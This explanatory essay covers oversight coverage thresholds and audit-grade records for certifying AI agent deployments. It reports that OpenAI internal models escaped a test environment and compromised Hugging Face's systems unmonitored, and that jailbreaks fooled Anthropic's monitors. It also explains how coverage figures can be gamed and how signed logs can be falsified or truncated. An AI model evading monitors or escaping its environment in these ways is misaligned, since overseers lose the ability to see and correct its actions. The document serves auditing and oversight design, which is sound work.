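# Oversight coverage thresholds in the certification of AI deployments

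## What is an oversight coverage threshold, and why might a certificate depend on one?

An oversight coverage threshold is the minimum share of an AI agent's actions that must have received a specified form of oversight before an independent body will certify the agent's deployment. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it look up an order, change a file, send a message or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. A threshold might require, for example, that 99.9% of the agent's actions over 30 days have records good enough for an outsider to audit. The idea is new, and Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who define an auditable agent system by seven limits of this general kind in *Auditable Agents*, concede that they have no empirical guidance on where to set them.

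Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, checks the returns policy, pays refunds and writes back. It takes one million actions in 30 days. Some weeks later, a customer complains that her refund went to somebody else's card. The shop's insurer, pricing cover against refund fraud, wants to know how often that happens, and a regulator wants to know whether the agent followed the shop's published policy. All three need to know whether anyone can find out what the agent did. Nian and colleagues split this into three questions, which ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can answer these with confidence for most deployed agent systems, because logs tend to leave out failed attempts, approvals and handoffs between agents.

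The people asking will often be outsiders. Of the 480 AI incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), internal monitoring caught 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings brought the other 456 to light. The 5% figure probably understates what companies catch, since faults they fix quietly may never reach a list of incidents. But when a complaint comes from outside, somebody has to work backwards from it to find out what happened. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company where two developers spent about 32 person-hours installing a tool that traces each call to a language model. Before that, one of the company's engineers said, the team relied on customers' descriptions of errors, "which were often incomplete".

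### From actions to a percentage

An action is one step by which an agent affects or queries something outside itself, such as looking up an order, paying a refund or handing a case to another agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same unit, the single tool call, to examine 998,481 steps taken by agents running on the company's Claude models. Anthropic chose this unit because it could not reliably link separate requests from its customers' agents into whole sessions.

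Counting single steps can miss harm that lies in a sequence whose steps all look innocent. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call passes inspection alone, but the three in a row amount to theft. The same problem arises when the refund agent changes the payment details on an account and then refunds an order to the new card. So an auditor needs records from which to reconstruct the sequence, as well as a high count of steps.

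The scope is the set of actions that the percentage is a fraction of. It might be everything the refund agent does, or only the steps that touch money. Coverage is then simple division:

coverage = in-scope actions that received the stated oversight ÷ all in-scope actions

The threshold is the lowest value of that fraction at which the certifier, the independent body that checks the deployment, may issue a certificate. With all one million actions in scope, a threshold of 99% allows 10,000 actions without an adequate record, 99.9% allows 1,000, and 99.99% allows 100.

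### Recorded, monitored, reviewed

"Oversight" in this fraction can mean at least three things, and companies' public figures do not always make clear which.

Recorded coverage is the share of actions that left an adequate record. Nian and colleagues describe an inadequate one, a log which shows that an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the data returned, so no auditor could reconstruct the action. For the refund agent, a line reading "refund issued", with no amount, order or recipient, would be similarly inadequate. An audit-grade record has to meet five conditions, concerning the action, its context, its compliance with policy, the party responsible and the trustworthiness of the evidence.

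Monitored coverage is the share of actions that an automated monitor, often another AI model, has read to look for trouble. The shop might have a monitor flag any refund larger than the original order. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this share from whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour and whether anyone acts on the flag in time. The distinction seems worth making, because an action still counts as monitored if the monitor that read it was fooled. The paper reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that basic jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a model's safeguards) reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the attack.

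Reviewed coverage is the share of actions that a person examined, either before or after they were taken. For a busy agent this share will be small. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each of the refund agent's million actions, reviewing the month's actions would take about 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for about fifty people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends that people make decisions at selected points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is.

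Figures for human involvement can look much higher than this arithmetic would suggest. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". A Claude model classified the calls from what it could see around each one, and the category is loose enough to include both a person who set the goal in the morning and a person who checked the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, also criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" as loose, and recommends measuring whether people detect problems and intervene well, rather than whether an approval button exists. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the survey counts the exchange as notification, not control.

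Less approval does not always mean less supervision. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though Anthropic sells the product. Either way, a figure for approvals alone would show the decline in approvals but not the rise in interruptions.

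The shop could truthfully report that 99.9% of its refund deployment's actions were recorded, 95% monitored and 0.5% reviewed in the same month, so "99.9% oversight coverage" means little unless the shop says which of the three it measured. The recorded share comes first for an outsider who arrives later, because without a record nobody can show that a monitor read an action live or that a manager approved it.

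### Testing before release is something else

Developers of AI agents have borrowed the word "coverage" from software engineers, who use it for tests. Test coverage is the share of possible situations, or of known requirements, that somebody tried out before release. For example, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios built from a formal description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, while scenarios built around imagined types of customer covered 33.1%. Their framework also ends in a certificate, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

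Oversight coverage divides by what the agent did, while a tester divides by a list of possible events that somebody had to think up. For agents, that list can never be complete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence of actions in advance. It adds that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most companies deploying agents can afford.

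Testing still has the large advantage of coming before the harm. In a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal found that a screening agent had missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Perfect records would have helped the bank explain that mistake to a regulator later. An organization could reasonably want high coverage in both testing and records, and a high figure for one is no evidence about the other.

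### What a certificate adds

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international standard, defines much of the settled vocabulary of certification. A scheme owner, which may be a public authority, a trade association or a certifier, maintains the rules on what the requirements are, what they apply to and how to check them. The certifier examines the deployment. It must be independent of the company and have no interest as a user of the product. A consultant who audits the company under the company's control does not qualify, and ISO/IEC class that work as the company's own. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers, but ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory.

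For the refund agent, a certificate might attest that at least 99.9% of in-scope actions between 1 and 30 June had audit-grade records. The shop could meet this requirement even if every refund was wrong, as long as it had documented them properly. The certificate gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. It also covers a month that is over, while the insurer cares about next month. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. Checking a coverage figure is verification. To extend the assurance to later months, the certifier has to repeat its checks, which the standard calls surveillance, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the deployment stops meeting the requirement. Otherwise the certificate lasts until the expiry date set by the scheme.

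A company can also announce its own figure, in a statement that ISO/IEC call a declaration. The statement may well be true, but a reader usually cannot tell what would make it false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a checkable claim to fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao's worked example rewrites "a person approves every external email" as a much narrower claim, which covers only emails with attachments, sent in one month under one version of one policy, and allows a person to approve them in batches. Under Zhao's rule, one proven violation defeats such a claim about *every* action. A threshold replaces "every" with a share, which tolerates a counted number of failures and therefore needs sampling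 methods that Zhao leaves aside.

A declared coverage figure can leave out important activity, as OpenAI's experience shows. The company reported that less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of its internal agents' activity went unmonitored. Later, as Charnock and colleagues recount, some of its internal models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read the models' reasoning missed this because they were not running on those tests. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. These findings don't show that the original figure was false, but an independent certifier would have had reason to ask what it excluded.

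In the discussion under *Article 14 at runtime*, Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for recording agents' actions, says that a company without evidence of what its agents did is only vouching for itself. He calls this "governance-by-affidavit".

### For and against a single number

A numerical threshold is useful because people can compare and check coverage figures. A buyer choosing between two refund agents can compare 99.9% with 97%, provided that both vendors used the same scope and the same standard of record. A certifier can test a vendor's figure by drawing actions at random and looking for their records. A number also leaves less room for argument than a requirement of "appropriate logging", because a vendor allowed 1,000 missing records can hardly argue that 1,400 is acceptable. High coverage also seems technically achievable. Nian and colleagues report that a checkpoint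 which inspects and records each tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The tool is their own, and other groups have not yet replicated the result.

However, the decimals in a threshold suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A percentage counts looking at the order history the same as making a payment. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If the refund agent's work had the same mix, about 8,000 of its million actions would be irreversible. A 99.9% threshold permits 1,000 unrecorded actions, and if all of them were irreversible, one in eight irreversible actions would have no record and the certificate would still stand. Companies can also game a target. A shop with 2,000 unrecorded actions in a million is at 99.8% and fails, but if it has the agent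 perform another million trivial, well-recorded status checks, it reaches 99.9% and passes. Remy Wehrung, replying to Sirkkavaara, argues that the deeper question is why the company gave the agent those powers, which even a complete count of its actions doesn't answer.

People in several fields have dealt with parts of this problem before. In certification, some people write a requirement and others check it. Manufacturers developed acceptance sampling, which judges a whole batch from a random sample. Engineers who run large online services set service level objectives, such as answering 99.9% of requests properly over 30 days, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget, the amount of failure they allow. Financial auditors test whether the books are complete by starting from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and tracing them into the accounts. Economists and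 social scientists have studied Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. Of the problems these fields face, checking completeness is the one that agents make worst. A factory inspector can count the bolts in a crate, but a certifier who counts an agent's actions from its log will miss any that left no record, because, as Zhao observes, no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down.

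## What makes a record audit-grade?

A record is audit-grade when an outsider can use it to reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. Nian and colleagues identify five properties a record needs to support that verdict: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage (the context of an action), policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. They offer no formal proof that the list is complete.

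The main example is an office agent that looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained information that should have stayed private. The log accurately records a database query and a sent message. But it omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or reworded a blocked one to get it through.

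### Seven measures, all of which must pass

Nian and colleagues give each of the five properties two measures, and their definition of auditability sets thresholds for seven of the ten. The other three, such as the time needed to verify a log, only describe how well or how efficiently an audit runs. Several of the seven count policy-relevant steps, meaning the tool calls, queries, file operations, approvals and handoffs that matter to an audit of the deployment. In the email example, suppose the run had four such steps (the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sent message), each in its own phase. Suppose also that the company has two rules: emails may go only to existing customers, and a person must approve each one first.

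| Measure | What it measures | Email run |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Share of policy-relevant steps that left any trace in the record | 2 of 4 |
| Record fidelity (RF) | Share of the fields needed to reconstruct a step, averaged over the steps that left a trace | 100% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Share of the run's phases, such as a retry or an approval, that an auditor can identify | 2 of 4 |
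| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Share of machine-checkable rules that an auditor can decide from the record | 1 of 2 |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Share of policy-relevant steps whose whole chain of responsibility is recoverable | 1 of 4 |
| Integrity strength (IS) | Protection against alteration, from level 0 to level 3 | Unaffected |

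Five of the seven measures show the gap. Record fidelity stays perfect because it covers only the steps that left a trace, so a log with the strongest available signature could still omit half of what happened. Attribution is worst because the log includes the sent message but not the person who approved it. The action coverage rate depends on what the company counts as policy-relevant. If it had counted only completed tool calls, the score would be two out of two, but the phase measures would still show the gap.

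The pairing matters because one measure alone can hide a gap. An agent can have an action coverage rate of 100% and a record fidelity near zero if every entry records only that a tool ran. Likewise, a run with 90% of its phases on record might be missing a phase of one step or one of a thousand steps.

The formal definition of auditability combines all seven. A run is auditable, relative to a given set of rules and a given record, if

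ACR ≥ τ₁, RF ≥ τ₂, LPC ≥ τ₃, GB ≤ τ₄, SPDR ≥ τ₅, AC ≥ τ₆ and IS ≥ τ₇

where each τ is a threshold that the deployment sets for itself. (How high to set them is a separate problem.) There is no averaging across measures, so excellent signatures cannot make up for missing approvals. The result also depends on the rules. If the company adds a rule that its old logs cannot settle, last month's run may stop being auditable although nobody has touched the log.

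These calculations assume that someone knows what really happened. An auditor who has only the email agent's log sees two entries and has no reason to suspect that a third is missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage has a version of this problem, because it cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that agents may need to log an explicit marker when they enter and leave each phase.

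### One missing field

Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns policy checkability. It states that a rule a program could otherwise check is undecidable from the record if a field needed to decide it is missing from every step that could have supplied it. The proof is short, since deciding the rule requires all the fields and the record lacks at least one. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep.

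Log formats are uniform, so a field missing from the format is missing from every record. Suppose the refund agent's shop requires a manager to approve any refund above £200 before the agent pays it. To check this, an auditor needs the amount, the approval, the approver's identity, and the times of approval and payment. If the log format has no place for approvals, the auditor can't tell from the log whether any large refund that month followed the rule. The same is true of every other rule about approvals, such as one that forbids an employee to approve a refund on a case she opened herself. Logging more events in the same format would not help. A shop therefore has to write down its rules before it designs its log.

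The proposition has limits, since a separate approvals system with its own log can supply the missing field. Missing fields are also more likely to prevent an auditor from proving compliance than from proving a breach, because some violations can be proved from part of the evidence. If a refund must have approval and must not exceed the price of the order, a £90 refund on a £60 order breaks the policy whatever the approval log contains.

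A missing approval is also ambiguous. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the log that should contain the permission for an email was lost in a storage migration. Zhao judges the email "undecidable", because the permission may well have existed, and counts the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. It seems right to treat refunds the same way, with the auditor failing the record but not accusing the agent of breaking the rule.

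Proposition 1 applies only to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields. Checking a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" requires judgement about meaning, and they list this among the open problems.

### Unaltered logs that cannot settle the question

A court or regulator needs findings of fact, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment, or whether delegated authority was still valid when the agent used it. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report from July, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can support such a finding only if it contains two things. The first is a typing, which links a recorded event to the relevant legal category ("this file is protected data"). The second is the relation on which the answer depends, such as what came from what, or who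 held authority at that moment.

Janssen's fullest example has two agents in one company. Agent A is allowed to read confidential information in a deal room, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows A reading and B sending, both with permission. The legal question is whether anything A read reached the desk through B, and an entry about either action alone doesn't show this.

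The refund agent has a simpler version of the problem. An unaltered log entry shows £60 going to a card ending in 4417, but the customer says the card isn't hers. To settle the complaint, an auditor needs to know how that card relates to the one that paid for the order. It is harder still to determine whether a manager could have stopped the refund, because the time of the payment doesn't show whether anyone had the authority and enough time to intervene.

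Janssen's argument is partly true by definition, because it defines a "bare" log as one without typing or relations and then shows that such a log cannot answer questions about them. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' real records already contain both. A planned experiment, not yet run, would test this by giving the same cases to three panels of practitioners: one with only an action log, one with the log and a map of what was derived from what, and one with typed events and their relations. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion is false or trivial. Real investigators may well do better than Janssen predicts, since they can also ask the card processor or read the contracts.

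The criterion covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, so it leaves out fairness and robustness. As Janssen notes, it makes records legible but does not guarantee that they are truthful. A record can have every type and relation it needs and still be false.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

Of the properties that make a record audit-grade, vendors advertise evidence integrity most readily, often as "tamper-proof logs". It relies on two old techniques, hash chains and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and changing one digit of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone changes record 500 from £60 to £600, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. A digital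 signature is made with a secret key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection for log entries. At level 0, people can edit entries without detection, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together. Level 2 adds a hash chain. Level 3 adds signatures, so that a third party can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

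Even at level 3, someone who controls the whole log and its key can alter record 500, recompute every later hash and sign everything again, and the chain will still verify. Zhao's remedy is to have another party keep a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, so that an auditor can compare the chain with it. Removing the newest entries is easier. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that the shortened chain still verifies because every remaining link is intact. Signing an old log can only help detect later changes, since nobody can show that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

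A record can also be false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a programming harness, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models did most of that examination, although a second model from another company also found none.

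Careful reading often misses altered records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and mixed them with clean ones. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers had refined their alterations until they were hard to spot, so clumsier forgeries would presumably be caught more often.

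People who build protected logs often acknowledge these limits. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, and says that this does not automatically prove authorship, authorization, truthfulness or correctness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a similar system, lists completeness as a non-goal. So an auditor needs to know who wrote a record and who holds the signing key, as well as whether the signature verifies. A record from a payment gateway outside the agent's control is better evidence than a signed record from the agent's own software. Auditors need a different kind of check for actions that left no record.

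### What the experiments measured

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built the checkpoint that Nian and colleagues cite, and their paper, *AEGIS*, provides evidence that writing good records doesn't make agents unusably slow. The checkpoint passes each tool call to a gateway, which extracts all the text, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the company's rules. The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Each decision goes into a signed, hash-chained log.

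Yuan and colleagues measured the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds by timing 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The delay was under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds. For the refund agent's million actions, the median delay would add up to about 2.3 hours over the month, but the delay on each action would be too short for a customer to notice.

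False alarms may be a bigger problem. The gateway flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled a known attack. At that rate, the refund agent would trigger 12,000 false alarms a month. The true figure could be much lower, because the shop's queries are repetitive and staff could write exceptions for them, but 500 calls are too few to tell. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the same researchers built.

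These numbers don't measure the quality of the records. Yuan and colleagues did not count how many actions their log missed, or how many rules like the shop's an auditor could check using it. Their system does not cover calls that bypass the software it is attached to. Nian and colleagues rate its coverage of responsibility as partial because it records which component made the call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. The test mainly shows that writing a signed record for each intercepted call adds little overhead.

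*Auditable Agents* has two other kinds of evidence. The first is an automated security scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible but indirect, and the raw count may include many false positives. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

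The other strand of research is about what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues used a method that hides a faint statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for other methods. This could help identify which agent drafted a misleading message to a customer, but it can't recover facts that were never written down, such as the amount of a refund.

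All three tools come from the same group of researchers, as they acknowledge. They have not carried out a complete audit, which would measure all five properties on one deployed system and end with a verdict. The framework carefully describes what an audit needs, but nobody has yet shown that a working deployment meets those requirements.

### Draft formats with no official standing

Certification would be easier if every vendor logged actions in the same format. Sharif (2026) proposes one in *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists Sharif's first version as an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted. The second version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027 and carries the usual warning to cite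 it only as "work in progress".

The draft requires twelve fields in each record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. One field states whether the record was written before or after the action. Sharif added it because a log written afterwards cannot prove that the action had to pass a check first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record of the decision before any money moves, and a record of the result should follow.

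In a worked example, a gateway separate from the agent writes six records of a £500 transfer: the start of the session, a request to check the recipient against sanctions lists, the answer ("clear"), the decision to approve, the payment and the close. For the refund agent, such records would be a large improvement on "refund issued". But to protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so the log holds a hash of the payment details instead. The £500 appears only as a cost estimate in the approval record, and the recipient appears nowhere in readable form. An auditor cannot recover the recipient from the hash, and can only use it to check exact payment details they already have.

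A rule that refunds must go back to the original card would therefore be undecidable from this log alone, by Proposition 1. The shop would need to keep the readable details in a separate data store, which the draft permits if the shop controls access to it and links it to the log. Zhao found a similar gap in an IETF working group's draft on agent identity. That draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as its recipient.

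Certifiers who want a standard for audit records today have to write their own, because the other proposals are at an equally early stage. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft, last updated in September. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (IETF, 2026), a request for an IETF session on the subject, still had the status "Proposed" when Kühlewind last updated it in May.

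### A pass/fail rule for one refund

The seven measures describe whole runs, but a coverage figure counts single actions, which averages describe poorly. If every refund record needs ten fields and the log always omits the destination card, record fidelity is 90%, but the shop cannot answer the customer's complaint about any refund it has paid. To count records, a certifier needs a rule that each one either passes or fails.

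Such a rule can follow the five properties, with a stricter version of the last. A refund record passes if an auditor, using only that record and the entries linked to it, can do all of the following:

1. State the order, the amount, the card or account that received the money, the time, and whether the payment went through.
2. See any approval and any earlier attempt at the same refund that failed or met a block, or find an explicit entry that there were none.
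3. Decide whether the refund complied with each rule on a list fixed in advance, under the version of the policy in force at the time. The list should include whether the money went back to the card that paid.
4. Trace the refund from the payment tool, through every agent that handled the case, to the customer's request and any employee who approved it.
5. Confirm that a component outside the agent's control wrote the record, that its signature verifies, and that the chain matches a checkpoint in another party's hands.

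If a record fails any of these tests, the action is nonconforming, and "cannot tell" counts as a failure. If the agent sends £60 to a stranger's card and the record shows exactly that, the record passes, and the shop is accountable for a proven mistake. The record fails if it omits the card, even when the agent refunded the right customer. The record of a £300 refund also fails if the approval was lost in a storage migration, even if the manager remembers giving it.

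A broken chain is harder to handle, because one bad link makes the records around it doubtful too. A strict certifier would fail every record made since the last checkpoint that still matches. The refund agent takes about 1,390 actions an hour, so with hourly checkpoints a single break could cause more than the 1,000 failures that a 99.9% threshold allows if every action is in scope. With checkpoints every five minutes, the same break would cause at most about 116 failures.

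The rule also has to give the same answer no matter who applies it. When two people rechecked 33 of the judgements about agent frameworks in Dai and colleagues' study, they agreed with the original assessor, a language model, on 26. Disagreement on that scale would make a 99.9% threshold meaningless. Even an auditor who wrongly fails one good record in a hundred would make a deployment with 99.9% coverage appear to have 98.9%. Most of the checking therefore has to be mechanical, with people rechecking the records that fail.

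## What should the coverage figure be a fraction of?

A pass/fail rule for single records settles the numerator of the coverage fraction, but the choice of denominator can change the result just as much. Suppose that in June the refund agent takes 10,000 high-risk actions, which move money or change a customer's payment details, and 990,000 low-risk ones, such as looking up an order. A fault in the payment tool's logging loses half of the high-risk records, and every other record passes. The shop could truthfully report coverage of 50%, 97.5%, 99.5% or 99.9%, depending on the denominator it chose.

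### Actions, sessions, requests and tokens

Coverage could be measured in actions, sessions, requests or tokens. For the refund agent, a session is one conversation with a customer. A request is one call from the agent's software to the language model, and a token is a fragment of text (about three-quarters of an English word) that models read and write. Suppose the month's million actions took place in 200,000 conversations and needed 1.25 million requests, in which the model wrote 300 million tokens. Suppose also that each lost record belonged to a different conversation, and that each action whose record was lost took one request and 60 tokens.

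| Unit | Total in June | Lost to the fault | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 200,000 | 5,000 | 97.5% |
| Action | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Request | 1,250,000 | 5,000 | 99.6% |
| Token | 300,000,000 | 300,000 | 99.9% |

If coverage were counted by token, the shop would meet a 99.9% threshold with half of its payments unrecorded, because an instruction to pay a refund is much shorter than an explanation of the returns policy. The number of tokens a model writes has little to do with how much harm it could do.

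Counting sessions is useful because an investigator usually needs the whole conversation. But the session figure depends heavily on how the lost records are spread across conversations. If the 5,000 lost records had come from 500 conversations with ten each, session coverage would be 99.75% instead of 97.5%. The shop would also have to define when a session counts as covered. If one good record is enough, nearly every conversation passes. Sessions also vary in length, from a five-step refund to an afternoon of programming with several thousand steps, and an agent that runs continuously has no obvious point where one session ends.

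The action seems the best unit for a certificate, because it is closest to what customers complain about and what an insurer pays for. But if the payment tool accepts a list of orders, the agent could refund 400 customers in one call, and one missing record would leave all 400 payments unexplained. The shop should therefore count each refund in a batch as a separate action.

Requests and tokens are still useful as a check on the action count, since a company's billing system usually counts them separately from the agent's log. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR recommends something similar for AI developers, who would keep careful accounts of all inference (every run of a model) and compare these with the monitor's own logs.

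### Which agents, tools and runs

The easiest scope to measure is everything that passes through the logging system, and it is close to useless. If the shop counts only the actions that its gateway intercepted, and the gateway records everything it intercepts, coverage is 100% however many refunds went by another route. So the scope has to rest on something other than the oversight itself. It could be, for example, every action by any agent that can spend the shop's money or read its customers' data. (Finding out how many such actions there were is a separate and harder problem.)

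For the shop, that definition would include a helper agent that examines photos of damaged goods, a copy of the refund agent that staff use in the back office, and a new version on trial with a few customers. It would exclude a test copy that works on invented orders and can't reach real accounts. A definition that listed tools or products by name would be simpler to apply, but it would go out of date whenever the shop connected something new.

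AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because they run many agents internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators check whether monitors cover the traffic that matters most. Their examples include evaluation runs, calls between agents, and activity that touches sensitive data, production systems, training infrastructure or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also say developers do not currently disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. That seems right for total internal activity, although OpenAI has published a figure for its coding agents.

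A certification can set its scope with a claim about every place where agents run, instead of a percentage. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims for independent evaluators to test from inside a developer, and the first is that monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts. A single context with no monitor would disprove this claim, however little traffic it carried. Testing the claim therefore catches gaps that a percentage can miss, but it would not reveal that monitors were present everywhere and read only half the traffic.

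GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary about monitors that read agents' transcripts after the fact, recommends that companies report the monitored fraction separately for each type of deployment. The case for this is strong, because a total across deployments can hide a complete failure in one of them. A vendor that sold the refund agent to 1,000 shops of equal size could report 99.9% coverage across all of them while keeping no records at one, and the figure would be useless to that shop's insurer.

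Training runs also need a separate figure. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards its successes, which can produce a very large number of actions. Leaving these actions out can hide danger, since the OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face were running in tests that the monitors did not cover. But adding them to the same total could mislead. If training runs made up nine-tenths of all actions and the developer monitored them perfectly, it could monitor only 90% of the actions taken by its staff's agents and still report 99% coverage overall.

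### Eligible and actual coverage

A company usually knows which actions it has set up its systems to record or monitor. It may not know how many of them the systems really caught. METR calls traffic "eligible" when the developer intends it to reach a monitor. As Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains, some eligible traffic may still go unmonitored because of errors, bugs or load shedding, which means dropping work when a system is too busy. The two quantities are connected by a multiplication:

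actual coverage = eligible share × share of eligible actions that received the oversight

Suppose the tools connected to the shop's gateway account for 99.95% of the refund agent's actions, and the gateway writes a good record for 99.8% of those actions. Eligible coverage is 99.95%, but actual coverage is about 99.75%, so the shop would pass a 99.9% threshold on eligible coverage and fail it on actual coverage. About 2,500 records would be missing per million actions, while the shop would expect 500 from its settings.

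A certificate should depend on actual coverage, because a customer whose refund went astray gains nothing from the shop's intention to record it. Eligible coverage is still worth reporting as well. If it is low, more systems need to be connected, whereas if it is high but actual coverage is low, the existing system is unreliable. Eligible coverage is also much easier to estimate, since an engineer can often work it out from settings and traffic totals without a log of every failure, which is probably one reason companies and evaluators report it.

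For monitored and reviewed coverage, the shop also has to say how far through the process an action must get to count as covered. A monitor may flag a transcript that a later filter discards before anyone sees it. GovAI criticises Anthropic's public reporting because Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

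### Counting every action equally

The fault in the payment tool also shows what goes wrong when a shop pools actions of different risk:

(990,000 + 5,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.5%

A reader couldn't tell from the 99.5% figure that the shop can't account for half of its high-risk actions. Low-risk actions outnumber high-risk ones by 99 to 1, so they almost entirely determine the average.

Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect. If high-risk actions make up a share *s* of the total and the overall threshold is *T*, the worst coverage that the high-risk actions could have while the deployment still passes is

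1 − (1 − *T*) ÷ *s*

or zero, if the result is negative. With *s* at 1%, a threshold of 99.9% guarantees only that 90% of high-risk actions have records. A threshold of 99% guarantees nothing, because the shop could lose every high-risk record and still pass. The rarer the dangerous actions are, the weaker the guarantee becomes.

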